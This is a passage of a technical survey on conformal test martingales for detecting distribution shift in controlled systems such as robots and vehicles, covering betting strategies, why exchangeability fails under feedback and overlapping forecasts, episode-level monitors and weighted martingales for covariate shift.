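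Their two experiments show that plug-in bets can do much better than the simple mixture, but can also do worse. On 6,435 satellite image patches in their original order, the p-values had two peaks. The mixture ended with a wealth of 560 and the plug-in bets with $1.8 \times 10^{17}$. After the first 1,000 patches, the mixture would have had only 0.013, while the plug-in bets already had $3.7 \times 10^{15}$. On 9,298 handwritten digits, where small p-values were the main evidence against exchangeability, the mixture reached $2.0 \times 10^{10}$ and the plug-in bets $3.9 \times 10^8$. The plug-in bets did worse because they had to learn a shape that the mixture's power bets already had.

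Bhattacharyya and Ramdas cover every shape of departure from uniformity with simple bets that pay $1 + \theta(1 - a)$ if $p \le a$ and $1 - \theta a$ otherwise. A positive stake $\theta$ is a bet that too many p-values fall below the threshold $a$, and a negative one is a bet that too few do. They show that if the largest gap between the observed and expected shares of p-values below a threshold is $\delta$, then the gap is at least $\delta/2$ over an interval of thresholds of length $\delta/4$. With $\delta = 0.2$, for example, at least 5% of thresholds have a gap of 0.1 or more, so a gambler who spreads the capital over every threshold and both signs always has some of it on winning bets.

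Because the conformal p-values are exactly uniform under exchangeability, the wealth from a fixed betting rule has the same distribution for every exchangeable source, and a designer can simulate it with uniform random numbers. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) uses such simulations to calibrate alarm thresholds.

### Jumpers

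The *Simple Jumper* needs very little computation. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with three accounts. One bets on small p-values with the payoff $1.5 - p$, another on large p-values with $0.5 + p$, and the third does not bet. Before each step, the method pools 1% of each account's capital and divides it equally among the three. If the p-values shift from mostly small to mostly large, or the reverse, the account that had been losing still has capital to bet with.

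The expected payoff of the first account is 1.5 minus the mean p-value. When that mean is 0.5 given the earlier p-values, all three accounts break even in expectation, so the two active ones lose in the long run. The Simple Jumper therefore cannot detect a change that keeps this mean at 0.5.

Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, removes this limit with the *Legendre Jumper*. The Simple Jumper's payoff is $1 + \epsilon(2p - 1)$ for a stake $\epsilon$, and $2p - 1$ is the first of the shifted Legendre polynomials, all of which average zero between 0 and 1. The second gives the payoff

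$$1 + \epsilon\left[6\left(p - \tfrac12\right)^2 - \tfrac12\right], \qquad \epsilon \in \left\{-\tfrac12, -\tfrac14, 0, \tfrac14, \tfrac12\right\}.$$

A positive stake on the second polynomial is a bet that the p-values gather at both ends, and a negative stake is a bet that they gather in the middle. Stakes on the third polynomial are bets on skewness, and stakes on the fourth are bets on kurtosis, roughly the weight of the tails. In one simulation, the p-values have a U-shaped distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 0.156, nearly twice that of a uniform distribution. The first-degree jumper loses money, while the second-degree jumper's capital grows exponentially, with an expected profit of 22% per step in the account with the largest positive stake.

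If every combination of stakes across degrees gets its own account, four degrees and five stakes require 625 accounts, and the best combination receives only 1/625 of the pool. Szabadváry's *Variational Legendre Jumper* instead runs a separate jumper for each degree, takes the average stake from each, and places one combined bet. The next table gives the base-10 logarithm of the final wealth on 4,898 wines, with 1,599 earlier wines used for comparison.

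| Order of the wines | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degrees 1 to 3 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | −8.4 | −6.1 | −4.4 | −19.1 |
| Red, then white | 39.4 | 10.4 | 1.1 | 49.3 |
| White, then red | 32.4 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 38.3 |
| Original order | 56.2 | 15.8 | 19.9 | 88.9 |

This is far more evidence than an alarm requires. In a separate experiment with a threshold of 100, adding the second degree reduced the median delay only from 86 wines to 83. At a threshold of one million, it reduced the delay from 165 to 141.

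The first row matters more for a monitor that runs for months. On shuffled wines, the combined jumper's wealth falls to about $10^{-19}$, and it would have to regain that loss before it could signal a later change. To prevent this, Szabadváry splits the capital among five jumpers that pool 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of their capital at each step. The 100% jumper's opposing bets always cancel, so its share never changes and the total never falls below a fifth of the starting capital.

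### Why the gambler must not see the data

Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, reported that all known methods for testing exchangeability online used conformal martingales. The obvious alternative, betting directly on the next observation, cannot work. Suppose the data are coin tosses and a ticket pays $a$ for heads and $b$ for tails. The null hypothesis allows a coin of any bias $\pi$, so a fair ticket must satisfy

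$$\pi a + (1 - \pi)\,b = 1 \quad \text{for every } \pi \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

whatever the earlier tosses were. Only $a = b = 1$ does, and a gambler who buys this ticket at every step has a wealth of 1 forever. If the expected payoff may also be below 1, neither $a$ nor $b$ can exceed 1, and the wealth can never rise.

Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, prove this for yes/no data and explain it geometrically. If a gambler's bets are fair for every coin, they stay fair when someone swaps the coin after each toss, and such swaps can produce any sequence. In the terminology of robust models, the set of unchanging coins is not rectangular, and the smallest rectangular set that contains it allows any distribution over yes/no sequences.

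Conformal martingales avoid this problem because the gambler sees only the p-values. Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time, the score is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the first nine tosses are tails. Heads on the tenth toss would give a p-value below 0.1, and tails would give one anywhere between 0 and 1. For someone who knows the coin and has seen the nine tails, the probability that $p_{10}$ is below 0.1 is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 37\%$, so a bet on small p-values is far better than fair. The gambler can't tell that the tosses were all tails, because nine tails produce nine random numbers as p-values, and other sequences of tosses could have produced the same numbers. Averaged over all the sequences that could have produced them, the tenth p-value is uniform again.

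The p-values thus generate a coarser filtration than the data, and each bet can depend only on earlier p-values. A gambler cannot bet more because the robot is on a slope, as the monitors that looked up nearby states did. Such information has to be built into the score.

### An operator who also looks at the raw data

Operators look at camera images and logs as well as p-values, and may stop the robot because of something in the images or logs. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, work out which guarantees still hold when the decision to stop depends on this extra information.

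Ville's inequality bounds the probability of a false alarm over the whole run. An operator who stops early, for whatever reason, can only miss threshold crossings that would have come later. So anyone may watch the raw data, pause the robot or end the run without raising the false-alarm probability above 5%, provided that the scores remain exchangeable.

The wealth is no longer a valid e-value if the operator uses the raw data to decide when to read it. Choe and Ramdas simulated independent binary data with 30% ones and stopped at the first five zeros in a row. The null hypothesis was true, so the average wealth should have been at most 1, but it was 1.39 over 10,000 simulations. This matters when the wealth is averaged with other evidence or carried into another test. Even the average of two conformal martingales on the same data may not be a test martingale if they use different random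 numbers to break ties.

Choe and Ramdas repair this with an *adjuster*, an increasing function $A$ that satisfies $\int_1^\infty A(x)/x^2\,dx \le 1$. Applied to the highest wealth so far, it gives an e-process that remains valid for an operator who sees everything. One example is $A(x) = \sqrt{x} - 1$, which turns a peak of 20 into only 3.5 and needs a peak of 441 to give 20. Their default is

$$A(x) = \frac{x - 1 - \ln x}{(\ln x)^2},$$

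which needs a peak of about 950 to give 20 but loses less at very high wealth. They also prove that, in a certain sense, some such discount is unavoidable. In return, the adjusted figure never falls, because it depends on the peak.

### An e-process for yes/no data

Ramdas and colleagues found a way to test exchangeability on the full record without a supermartingale. It extends the earlier example of the gambler who played against two coins and reported the lower wealth. Here the gambler plays against coins of every possible bias and reports the lowest wealth of all:

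$$R_t = \frac{\text{probability that the gambler's predictions gave to the record}}{\text{highest probability that any single coin gives to it}}.$$

$R_t$ is an e-process for the same reason that the lower wealth in that example is one. The gambler bets that each outcome depends on the one before, using the add-½ rule with separate counts for outcomes that follow a 0 and outcomes that follow a 1. On the alternating record 0, 1, 0, 1, …, $R_t$ is 3.75 after six outcomes and 34 after ten, so a monitor with a threshold of 20 raises its alarm at the tenth.

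The Simple Jumper cannot exploit such patterns, since the p-values jump between the two halves of the interval and their mean stays near 0.5. In *Conformal testing*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2021) confirmed that it does poorly on chains that repeat the last outcome with probability 0.6 or 0.9. They then built conformal bets for these chains. The simplest bets that the next p-value will fall in the same half as the last. For a repeat probability of 0.6, it multiplies the capital by 1.2 if that happens and by 0.8 if not, which gives a growth rate of 0.02 and an alarm after about 150 steps. $R_t$ has the same long-run growth rate, but having to learn the probabilities lowers its logarithm by about $\ln t$, so it needs roughly 430 steps. The comparison favours the conformal bet, which is designed for a repeat probability given in advance, whereas $R_t$ works against every two-state chain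 that keeps moving between its states.

The e-process also fails to detect some patterns. A record that repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 forever is perfectly predictable, but each outcome is followed equally often by a 0 and a 1, so $R_t$ goes to zero. A gambler who remembers the last two outcomes would detect the pattern. Each extra step of memory doubles the log-wealth lost to learning, and the loss also grows with the number of possible outcomes. Sorting prediction errors into ten sizes and betting on how each depends on the last would lose about $45 \ln t$, or some 310 units of log-wealth after 1,000 steps. Conformal methods avoid this by reducing any observation to a single score.

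$R_t$ can also detect a change in a coin's bias, although its bets target dependence between neighbouring tosses. It exceeded $10^{20}$ on 5,000 tosses at 10% heads followed by 5,000 at 40%, because most of the heads fall in the second half, near other heads. On similar data, Vovk (2021), in *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*, reached about $10^{195}$ with a conformal martingale that spread its capital over a grid of simple threshold tickets. A conformal gambler who knew both biases and the time of the change would have reached about $10^{256}$.

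No method can detect every departure from exchangeability. If only the first toss uses a different coin, the sequence is not exchangeable, but no later toss provides any evidence of it. And an alarm does not necessarily mean that something has changed. $R_t$ also rejects exchangeability for 4,404 days of rain in north London, where one day's weather tends to carry over to the next.

### What a score can hide

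Suppose the prediction errors follow $N(0,1)$ for a long time and then their standard deviation doubles. If the score is the signed error, large errors become more common in both directions, so the share of p-values below 0.1 or above 0.9 rises from 20% to 52%, but the mean p-value is still 0.5. Whether the gambler profits from this change depends on the bet. The table gives growth rates just after four possible changes, for signed errors and a long reference record.

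| Change in the errors | Power bet, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Best Simple Jumper account | Best degree-2 account | Best possible bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.125 |
| Mean falls by 0.5 | −0.38 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.125 |
| Standard deviation doubles | 0.23 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Standard deviation halves | −0.31 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

When the spread of the errors changes, the Simple Jumper's best account is the one that does not bet. The power bet detects wider errors because its gains on tiny p-values outweigh its losses on large ones. If the score is the absolute error, wider errors give smaller p-values, and the Simple Jumper can detect them too.

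But the absolute error discards the sign, and no bet can recover it. Suppose a model overshoots by half a standard deviation on average and then, after a repair, undershoots by the same amount. The errors change from $N(0.5, 1)$ to $N(-0.5, 1)$, but their absolute values have the same distribution. Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, proves that if observations are independent and a change does not alter the score's distribution, the p-values remain independent and uniform, so no conformal martingale that uses that score can detect the change.

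The same thing happens on the windy line if the robot flips a coin for its direction and the score records only slips, because the slip rate stays at 25% when the wind rises. A score that also recorded the side on which the robot missed would reveal the wind. In still air, 12.5% of moves end to the right of the intended cell and 12.5% to the left. In the wind, these shares are 22.5% and 2.5%, and a gambler who knew them would need about 33 steps to detect the change after a long calm period.

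Szabadváry measures how much a score hides by splitting the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $P$ is the old distribution of the observations, $Q$ the new one, and $P_S$ and $Q_S$ the distributions of their scores $s$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathrm{KL}(Q_S\,\|\,P_S) + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim Q_S}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right].$$

A conformal gambler can win only the first term. For the repaired model, the total is 0.5, enough to raise an alarm in about six steps. The first term is zero when the score is the absolute error.

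The score can hide a very large change in the data from the martingale. Szabadváry trained a classifier on handwritten digits and used its confidence as the score. He then replaced each digit in the stream with a letter on which the classifier was almost equally confident, and the martingale behaved as it had on digits. When he used letters without matching their scores, the martingale quickly detected the change.

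The likelihood ratio between the new and the old distribution hides nothing that distinguishes those two, but it requires the operator to know the new distribution in advance. In practice the choice is between imperfect scores. Vovk, Petej and colleagues trained predictors of wine quality on white wines and then switched to red. With the Simple Jumper and a threshold of 100, these were the median delays:

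| Predictor | Signed error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 55 | 88 |
| Random forest | 70 | 222 |
| Support vector regression | 156 | 720 |

The signed error did better because the predictions for red wines were off mainly in one direction. If the errors had only become more variable, the Simple Jumper would have needed the absolute error.

An operator who cannot predict the kind of change can run one monitor on each score and raise an alarm when either monitor's wealth reaches 40. Each monitor has a false-alarm probability of at most 2.5%, so the probability of any false alarm is at most 5%. Averaging the two wealths and raising an alarm at 20 does not have the same guarantee, because each monitor's bets are fair only to someone who sees that monitor's p-values alone.

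## Why data from a controlled system are rarely exchangeable

A conformal test martingale keeps its false-alarm guarantee only if the scores are exchangeable. In a controlled system, each state depends on the previous one and the controller reacts to what it observes, so the scores may not be exchangeable even if the dynamics never change. Kurečka and colleagues consider exchangeability generally inappropriate for such data, so they test the model's conditional predictions instead.

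### Alarms when nothing has changed

Raw states are the simplest case. Suppose a robot walks straight ahead and the score is its distance from its starting point. Each score is the largest so far, so the $n$th p-value lies between 0 and $1/n$. With the power bet that multiplies wealth by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, the expected log-wealth passes $\ln 20$ at the eighth step, even though the robot is moving exactly as its model predicts.

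Using prediction errors as scores solves this problem if the model is right. If the model is slightly wrong, the errors inherit some of the dependence between states. Suppose a cart's deviation from its target speed follows

$$v_{t+1} = 0.9\,v_t + w_t,$$

where the $w_t$ are independent draws from $N(0,1)$, but the model uses 0.8 instead of 0.9. The prediction error is then $0.1\,v_t + w_t$. Because the deviation $v_t$ persists, so does part of the error, and successive errors have a correlation of 0.14. A gambler who uses earlier p-values to predict the next one can achieve a growth rate of up to 0.026 per step, enough for an alarm after about 117 steps. A model that is wrong in the same way from the first step can therefore fail a test of exchangeability, even though it can also pass one.

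The third cause is feedback from the monitor. Suppose a cautious controller halves a robot's speed for the rest of the run once the wealth reaches 2, and that position errors are proportional to speed. By Ville's inequality, the wealth can reach 2 in up to half of the runs in which nothing is wrong. The slowdown then halves the errors, so bets on smaller errors can raise the wealth from 2 to the alarm threshold of 20 in about seven steps. A monitor with a nominal false-alarm probability of 5% could therefore raise a false alarm in nearly half of those runs.

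### 135 alarms in 135 runs

Han and Qu measured how badly the guarantee can fail in a realistic system. They used a *Kalman filter*, an algorithm that updates its estimates after every observation, to correct the forecasts of three networks with fixed weights that each predict the next 96 values of a series. They monitored the filter's errors with a conformal martingale. The score was the sum of the 96 squared errors, each divided by the variance the filter predicted, and they ranked each score among the latest 250. When the wealth reached 20, the monitor reset it to 1 and changed how the filter adapted for the next 50 steps, mainly by giving its old estimates less weight.

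Han and Qu used five public series: two from electricity transformers and one each for weather, electricity use and traffic. They ran the full system, a version that ignored the drift alarms, and a version with a simpler learner in place of the filter. They ran each version with three networks and three random seeds, for a total of 135 runs on data without artificial faults. Every run raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms. If the scores had been exchangeable and the monitor had followed the textbook method, the expected number of runs with any alarm would have been at most about seven.

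The alarms could have been correct, because weather and electricity use do change over time. Han and Qu also ran two control experiments. When they fed independent random scores into the same monitor, at most 1 of 60 runs raised an alarm. When they passed synthetic series with no drift through the whole system, all 60 runs raised alarms, with 33 to 42 per run and the first within 67 steps. The system therefore produced non-exchangeable scores even when the data did not drift.

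The alarms also made the filter's errors worse. During a brief episode of large errors in the weather series, repeated alarms kept the filter in its more adaptable state. With one network, the final average error rose from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. With the other two, the filter diverged in all six runs. The monitor did not help even with the sudden changes it was meant for. On synthetic series with such changes, the filter took 128 to 155 steps to recover with the monitor and 95 to 128 without it.

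These results come from a single configuration of the monitor. Its sliding window, resets and learned variances all depart from the textbook method, so it had no formal guarantee. The data are forecasting series, with no controller choosing actions. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values. The filter also received all 96 true values immediately, which is impossible in a real deployment. With a realistic delay, the full system no longer diverged on the weather series, but its errors were still larger than without the monitor.

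### Where the dependence came from

A follow-up study, *The Premise Is the Problem*, separates several of these causes. The table shows how many runs raised an alarm with a textbook martingale, which never resets and compares each score with all earlier ones. If the scores were exchangeable, at most 3 in 60 runs, or about 2 in 45, should raise an alarm on average.

| Data | Scores | Runs with an alarm |
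|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no drift | Filter keeps learning the noise level | 60 of 60 |
| Synthetic, no drift | Noise level held fixed | 1 of 60 |
| Synthetic, no drift | Correct model, separate noise for each forecast | 2 or 3 of 60 |
| Synthetic, no drift | Correct model, overlapping forecasts | 58 or 59 of 60 |
| Real | 96-step errors of the fixed networks, no filter | 45 of 45 |
| Real | One-step errors of the fixed networks, no filter | 45 of 45 |
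| Real | One-step errors divided by their recent average size | 12 of 45 |

The first two rows show why there were alarms on drift-free data. The filter began with far too high an estimate of the noise and was still lowering it when monitoring started. Since the score divides by this estimate, the average score rose from 90.2 to 96.1 although the noise stayed the same. The alarms disappeared when the filter was given longer to learn before monitoring. But holding the noise level fixed did not prevent alarms on the real series, so those must have had another cause.

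Overlap between successive scores is a major reason they are not exchangeable. A large error stays in the score for 96 steps, so one small p-value is usually followed by more. With the power bet above, four consecutive p-values of 0.05 turn a wealth of 1 into 25. If the p-values were independent, the chance that four in a row are all 0.05 or less would be 1 in 160,000. Such runs are much more likely here because neighbouring scores with this much overlap have a correlation of 0.99.

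Using only every 96th forecast removes the overlap and, for a correct model, restores the guarantee. On the real series, the martingale raised an alarm in 3% to 4% of the thinned records, compared with 63% to 67% of equally long blocks of consecutive scores. On the weather series, it still raised an alarm in 13% to 19% of the thinned records. Collecting the same number of scores also takes 96 times as long.

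A dynamics model usually predicts one step ahead, so the last two rows matter most here. One-step errors do not overlap, and no learner was involved, yet all 45 runs raised an alarm. Dividing each error by the recent average size reduced the number of runs with an alarm to 12, all on two of the five series. This suggests that the size of the errors varied over time, which is enough to break exchangeability even if their signs are unpredictable. However, if a robot's errors grow gradually, the divisor grows with them, so rescaling hides part of the change.

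A model that keeps learning can adapt to a change so well that its errors show almost no sign of it. When the experimenters added a lasting shift to the data, a related change detector raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the fixed networks, but in none when it monitored the filter, which had already adapted. An operator can therefore run a frozen copy beside the learning model and monitor the copy's errors.

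### One-step errors of a correct model

If the noise is normal and the model gives the right mean and standard deviation after every history and action, the standardised errors described earlier are independent draws from $N(0,1)$. This holds whatever the controller does, even if it reacts to the wealth. In the example of the robot that slows down, the model would predict smaller errors at half speed, so the distribution of the standardised errors would not change.

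An operator who trusted the model this far could bet against its probabilities directly and would not need a reference set. Conformal testing is useful when the model is wrong in a constant way. If the real standard deviations are 20% larger than predicted everywhere, the standardised errors are still independent draws from one distribution, $N(0, 1.2^2)$. The assumption is that this distribution is the same after every history and action. The cart's model violates this assumption because its error depends on the current speed. A model that is accurate on flat ground but not on slopes also violates it.

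### Whole episodes as the unit

If a robot repeats a task, a monitor can take one score from each attempt, so the steps within an attempt may depend on one another in any way. The attempts are exchangeable if each starts afresh, their conditions come from the same distribution, and the controller does not learn between attempts.

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha et al., 2022) describes an early monitor of this kind for robots. The monitor keeps a set of reference episodes that its neural network was not trained on. After each new episode, the network receives one image from that episode and one from a reference episode, in random order, and predicts which is more recent. If nothing has changed, each prediction has a 50% chance of being right. A correct prediction multiplies the wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, and the alarm threshold is 100.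 The network then trains on the new image, so it can learn to recognise changes it has not encountered before.

In their main experiment, Luo and colleagues used a flight simulator in which a camera guided an aircraft as it taxied along a runway. The reference episodes ran between 8 am and 5 pm, and the test episodes ran in time order from 5 pm as the light faded. Over 100 trials, they compared their monitor with two conformal martingales that measured how far each image was from its nearest neighbour.

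| Monitor | Average episodes before the alarm | Trials without an alarm | Average time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.45 | 0 | 5:12 pm |
| Conformal, raw images | 161.18 | 34 | 7:25 pm |
| Conformal, features from a trained network | 37.44 | 1 | 5:30 pm |

Two of the monitors gave a useful warning, because the aircraft consistently failed to taxi down the runway after about 6:20 pm. An average of 14.45 is close to the fastest possible, since bringing the wealth to 100 takes 13 guesses even if all of them are correct. In 300 trials without a shift, recency prediction gave two false alarms.

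In a hardware test, a robot floating on a smooth table had to dock at a visual target. The experimenters stuck another white strip on the target after each attempt. Recency prediction raised an alarm at attempt 21, and the robot failed at attempt 30. Neither conformal monitor raised an alarm before the failure. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single sequence of attempts.

The proof of the stated 1% guarantee assumes only that the guesses are exchangeable and that each has a 50% chance of being right, which is not enough. If the guesses were either all right or all wrong, with equal probability, they would meet both conditions and the wealth would still reach 100 in half of all runs. The proof needs each guess to have a 50% chance of being right given all earlier guesses. Using a fresh reference episode for every comparison ensures this, but drawing at random from the same set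 may not, because it can use an episode twice. The two false alarms in 300 trials give no sign that this mattered in practice.

Episode-level testing is also slow. It cannot react to a sudden fault during an episode, and Luo and colleagues recommend it instead for gradual changes and for fleets, where many robots complete episodes at the same time. A later paper, *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024), runs several learned monitors on different sets of features, so that the pattern of alarms helps to diagnose what has changed. These monitors still depend on exchangeable samples.

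### Conformal tests for Markov data

Conformal testing can be used without assuming exchangeability. *The power of forgetting in statistical hypothesis testing* (Vovk, 2024) describes a more general framework of *online compression models*. The monitor keeps a summary of the data, and the null hypothesis specifies only how the data are distributed given that summary. Under exchangeability, the summary is the collection of observations without their order, and all orders are equally likely. The conformal p-value ranks the latest observation among those that could have come last, given the summary. If the data follow the compression model, the p-values are again independent and uniform, so the same bets can be used.

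*An optimality property of the Bayes-Kelly algorithm* (2024) lists Markov models as a possible application. For a Markov chain with a finite number of states, the summary can be the first state and the count of each transition. The probability of a sequence is the product of its transition probabilities, so sequences with the same summary are equally likely. For example, A, A, B, A and A, B, A, A both start at A and contain the transitions A→A, A→B and B→A once each. Given this summary, the last transition is B→A or A→A, each with probability 1/2. The monitor can rank these transitions, but the last state gives it no information because both sequences end at A.

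In a controlled system, the probability of a sequence also depends on the controller's choices. The argument still holds if the controller follows a fixed rule based only on the current state and the monitor treats each state-action pair as one state of the chain. It fails if the controller learns or if it reacts to the monitor.

A cruder approach, which works with any controller, is to keep a separate record of next states for each combination of state and action. If the dynamics are Markov and constant, each record consists of independent draws from one distribution, and the controller only determines when the next draw occurs. The operator can then run a conformal martingale on each of the $K$ records, choosing its bets using only that record's p-values, and raise an alarm when any martingale reaches $K/\alpha$. This keeps the total false-alarm probability at or below $\alpha$. On the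 13-cell line there are 26 records, so the threshold rises from 20 to 520, and each martingale advances only when the robot returns to the same cell and takes the same action.

Both methods test only whether the transition probabilities stay constant, and they need a state that includes everything relevant to the next step. A robot with continuous states almost never returns to exactly the same state, and grouping similar states generally destroys the Markov property. Valid methods can also be slow. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) warns that conformal prediction is very inefficient in some compression models. Vovk's worked examples use exchangeable and Gaussian data, so it is an open question how well the Markov version would work on a robot.

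### Control runs before deployment

Han and Qu recommend publishing the number of alarms on clean data alongside any anytime-valid claim, together with tests of the deployed code on data that satisfy the null hypothesis. For a controlled system, the following runs would locate most of the problems described above:

1. Feed independent random scores into the deployed monitor for as many steps as it will run in practice. Too many alarms here point to an error in the code or a harmful departure from the textbook method.

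2. Simulate a system with constant dynamics and run everything on it, including the controller, any learning and the response to alarms. This is the test that produced alarms in 60 of 60 runs.

3. Repeat the simulation with the monitor recording its alarms but not acting on them. If there are fewer alarms, feedback from the monitor is part of the cause.

4. Replay the scores from fault-free operation of the real system, first in their original order and then shuffled. Shuffled scores are exchangeable by construction. If only the original order causes alarms, the scores either depend on one another or changed during the recording.

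5. Add a fault of known size and check that the monitor detects it.

A few dozen runs give only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. One alarm in 60 runs is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 8%, and 60 runs without an alarm barely rule out a rate above 5%.

Shuffling can also provide a formal test. *DOMIC* (2026), a method for detecting changes in how two series depend on each other, compares correlations over time in the original data with those in shuffled copies. The test has an exact false-alarm level and, with enough data, detects any stable dependence that affects its five statistics, which cover the level and spread of each series and the lagged correlation between them.

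A lack of alarms does not prove that scores are exchangeable, because some changes leave the p-values uniform. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that this can happen even when the score makes the best use of full knowledge of the original distribution. A monitor may also raise few alarms because its bets are poor. On the real forecasting series, the power bet with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ raised an alarm in 5 of 90 runs, close to the nominal 5%. However, 60% of the way through each run, its log-wealth was more than 10,000 below the threshold, so it would almost certainly have missed a later fault.

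## Telling changed dynamics from changed operating conditions

Suppose a delivery vehicle moves to a new route, its prediction errors grow, and a conformal test martingale on those errors raises an alarm. The vehicle may now respond differently to the same commands, for instance because its tyres are worn, or it may respond as before but on a route with more gravel, where its motion is harder to predict.

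A change in operating conditions (covariate shift) alters how often each state and action occurs. A change in the dynamics (concept shift) alters the distribution of the next state after a given state and action. Only a change in the dynamics can make a correct dynamics model wrong, but a learned model's predictions can also get worse when only the operating conditions change. For example, if the training data contained little gravel, the model may never have been accurate on gravel, and a new route with more of it would then expose the error.

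The distinction also depends on what the state includes. If the vehicle's state includes its speed and steering angle but not the surface, the same state leads to different next states on gravel and on asphalt, so moving to the gravel route counts as a change in the dynamics.

### One score, two explanations

Suppose the vehicle does record the surface, which varies at random from step to step. The position error exceeds 2 centimetres on 5% of asphalt steps and 50% of gravel steps. The old route is 10% gravel, so 9.5% of all steps have a large error. The new route is half gravel, which raises this to 27.5%. A gambler who knew both overall rates would need about 23 steps to reach a wealth of 20, although nothing about the vehicle has changed.

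Badly worn tyres on the old route could also raise the overall rate of large errors to 27.5%, by increasing the rate on asphalt from 5% to 25%. A score that records only whether an error was large cannot distinguish the worn tyres from the new route.

A pooled score can also hide a fault. Suppose the vehicle moves to a route without gravel, while slight tyre wear raises the rate of large errors on asphalt from 5% to 9.5%. The overall rate stays at 9.5%, so a monitor of the pooled score cannot detect the wear.

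### Why the comparison needs an assumption

When the operating condition has only a few possible values, the simplest remedy is to compare gravel with gravel and asphalt with asphalt. For a continuous variable such as speed, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a test of conditional independence that is valid for every distribution does no better than random guessing. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) extends this result to the comparison of two data sets. Without further assumptions, no valid test does better than random guessing at detecting a change in how outcomes depend on a continuous input.

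The vehicle never drives at exactly the same speed twice. If the next state can depend on speed in an arbitrarily fine-grained way, even a tiny difference in speed could explain a change in the vehicle's behavior. A test that allows for every such dependence can never conclude that the dynamics changed.

A monitor therefore has to assume something. Sorting speeds into bins assumes that the mix of speeds within a bin does not matter. Betting against the model's own probabilities tests whether the dynamics follow the model, rather than whether they have changed. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) traces the main difficulty to estimating the average outcome for each input, and notes that a test given these averages could be valid and still have power. Another option is to assume we know how much more or less often each input now occurs.

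### Reweighting the old errors

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, take this last option with *weighted conformal test martingales*. They give each old observation a weight equal to the likelihood ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{g(x)}{f(x)},$$

where $f$ is the old density of the input $x$ and $g$ the new one. For a dynamics model, the input is the state and action. In the example, a gravel step has a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and an asphalt step a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$. Out of 100 old steps, the 10 on gravel then have the same total weight as the 90 on asphalt, as on the new route. Large errors make up 27.5% of the total weight, which is exactly their frequency on the new route.

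The weighted p-value of a new score $s_n$ is

$$p_n = \sum_i \tilde w_i\left[\mathbf 1\{s_i > s_n\} + \theta_n\,\mathbf 1\{s_i = s_n\}\right],$$

where the weights $\tilde w_i$ add up to 1 and include one for the new observation. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value, and the gambler can use the same bets.

The null hypothesis is now that the dynamics are unchanged *and* the likelihood ratio is correct. On the half-gravel route, if the monitor uses the right ratio, any alarm would be false. On the route without gravel, the old gravel steps get a weight of zero, so the expected rate of large errors is 5%. The slightly worn tyres raise it to 9.5%. A gambler who knew this rate would need about 176 steps to detect the fault, which was not visible in the pooled score.

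The p-values must also be independent. Prinster and colleagues at first claimed that they are independent for any data distribution, but corrected the theorem after a review assisted by an AI model, Claude Opus 5, exposed a gap. Their counterexample has two fair coin flips and a third outcome that depends on the order of the flips' results. Each p-value is uniform by itself, yet a gambler can expect a profit of 8.3% on the third bet. The corrected theorem allows the next observation to depend on which observations came before, but not on their order.

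Consecutive steps of a real vehicle break this condition, because its position at each step depends on its position at the step before. If gravel comes in long stretches, so do large errors. A gambler who bets on large errors throughout such a stretch could reach a wealth of 20 in about 27 steps, even if the weights are right and the tyres are sound. Using one randomly chosen step from each of many separate trips would avoid this, but it would be much slower.

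### When the weights are estimates

In practice, the new density is unknown, so WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and converts its probabilities into a ratio of new to old density. For example, if the classifier is trained on equal numbers of old and new steps and gives a gravel step a 5 in 6 chance of being new, the odds are 5 to 1 and the step's weight is 5.

An error in the estimated weights makes the null hypothesis false even if the dynamics have not changed. If the weights correspond to 30% gravel instead of the true 50%, the predicted rate of large errors is 18.5% of steps, and a false alarm is expected after about 124 steps. With an estimate of 45%, it is expected after about 2,300 steps. Ville's inequality still applies to the combined hypothesis that the dynamics are unchanged and the weights are correct. But the weights are almost never exactly correct,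 so the chance of wrongly attributing an alarm to changed dynamics is no longer limited to 5%. Overestimating the share of gravel can hide a fault.

Prinster and colleagues leave the effect of approximate weights to future work, but one of their simulations shows the problem. The monitor raised an alarm when it used a logistic regression that could not separate the old inputs from the new ones, but raised none on the same change when it used a small neural network that separated them well.

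Their implementation weakens the guarantee in two more ways. Once reweighting begins, it compares every new observation with the same fixed set of old ones, because the exact calculation takes too much computation. The p-values are then no longer independent, and the theorem directly covers only the first reweighted step. Fresh reference data for every step, or a reference set large enough to represent the old scores exactly, would restore the guarantee. The implementation also deliberately lowers the p-value when an input is so unlike the old data that the prediction set would have to include every possible outcome. This speeds up alarms, for example on ice that the vehicle has never driven on, but the lowered p-values are not valid.

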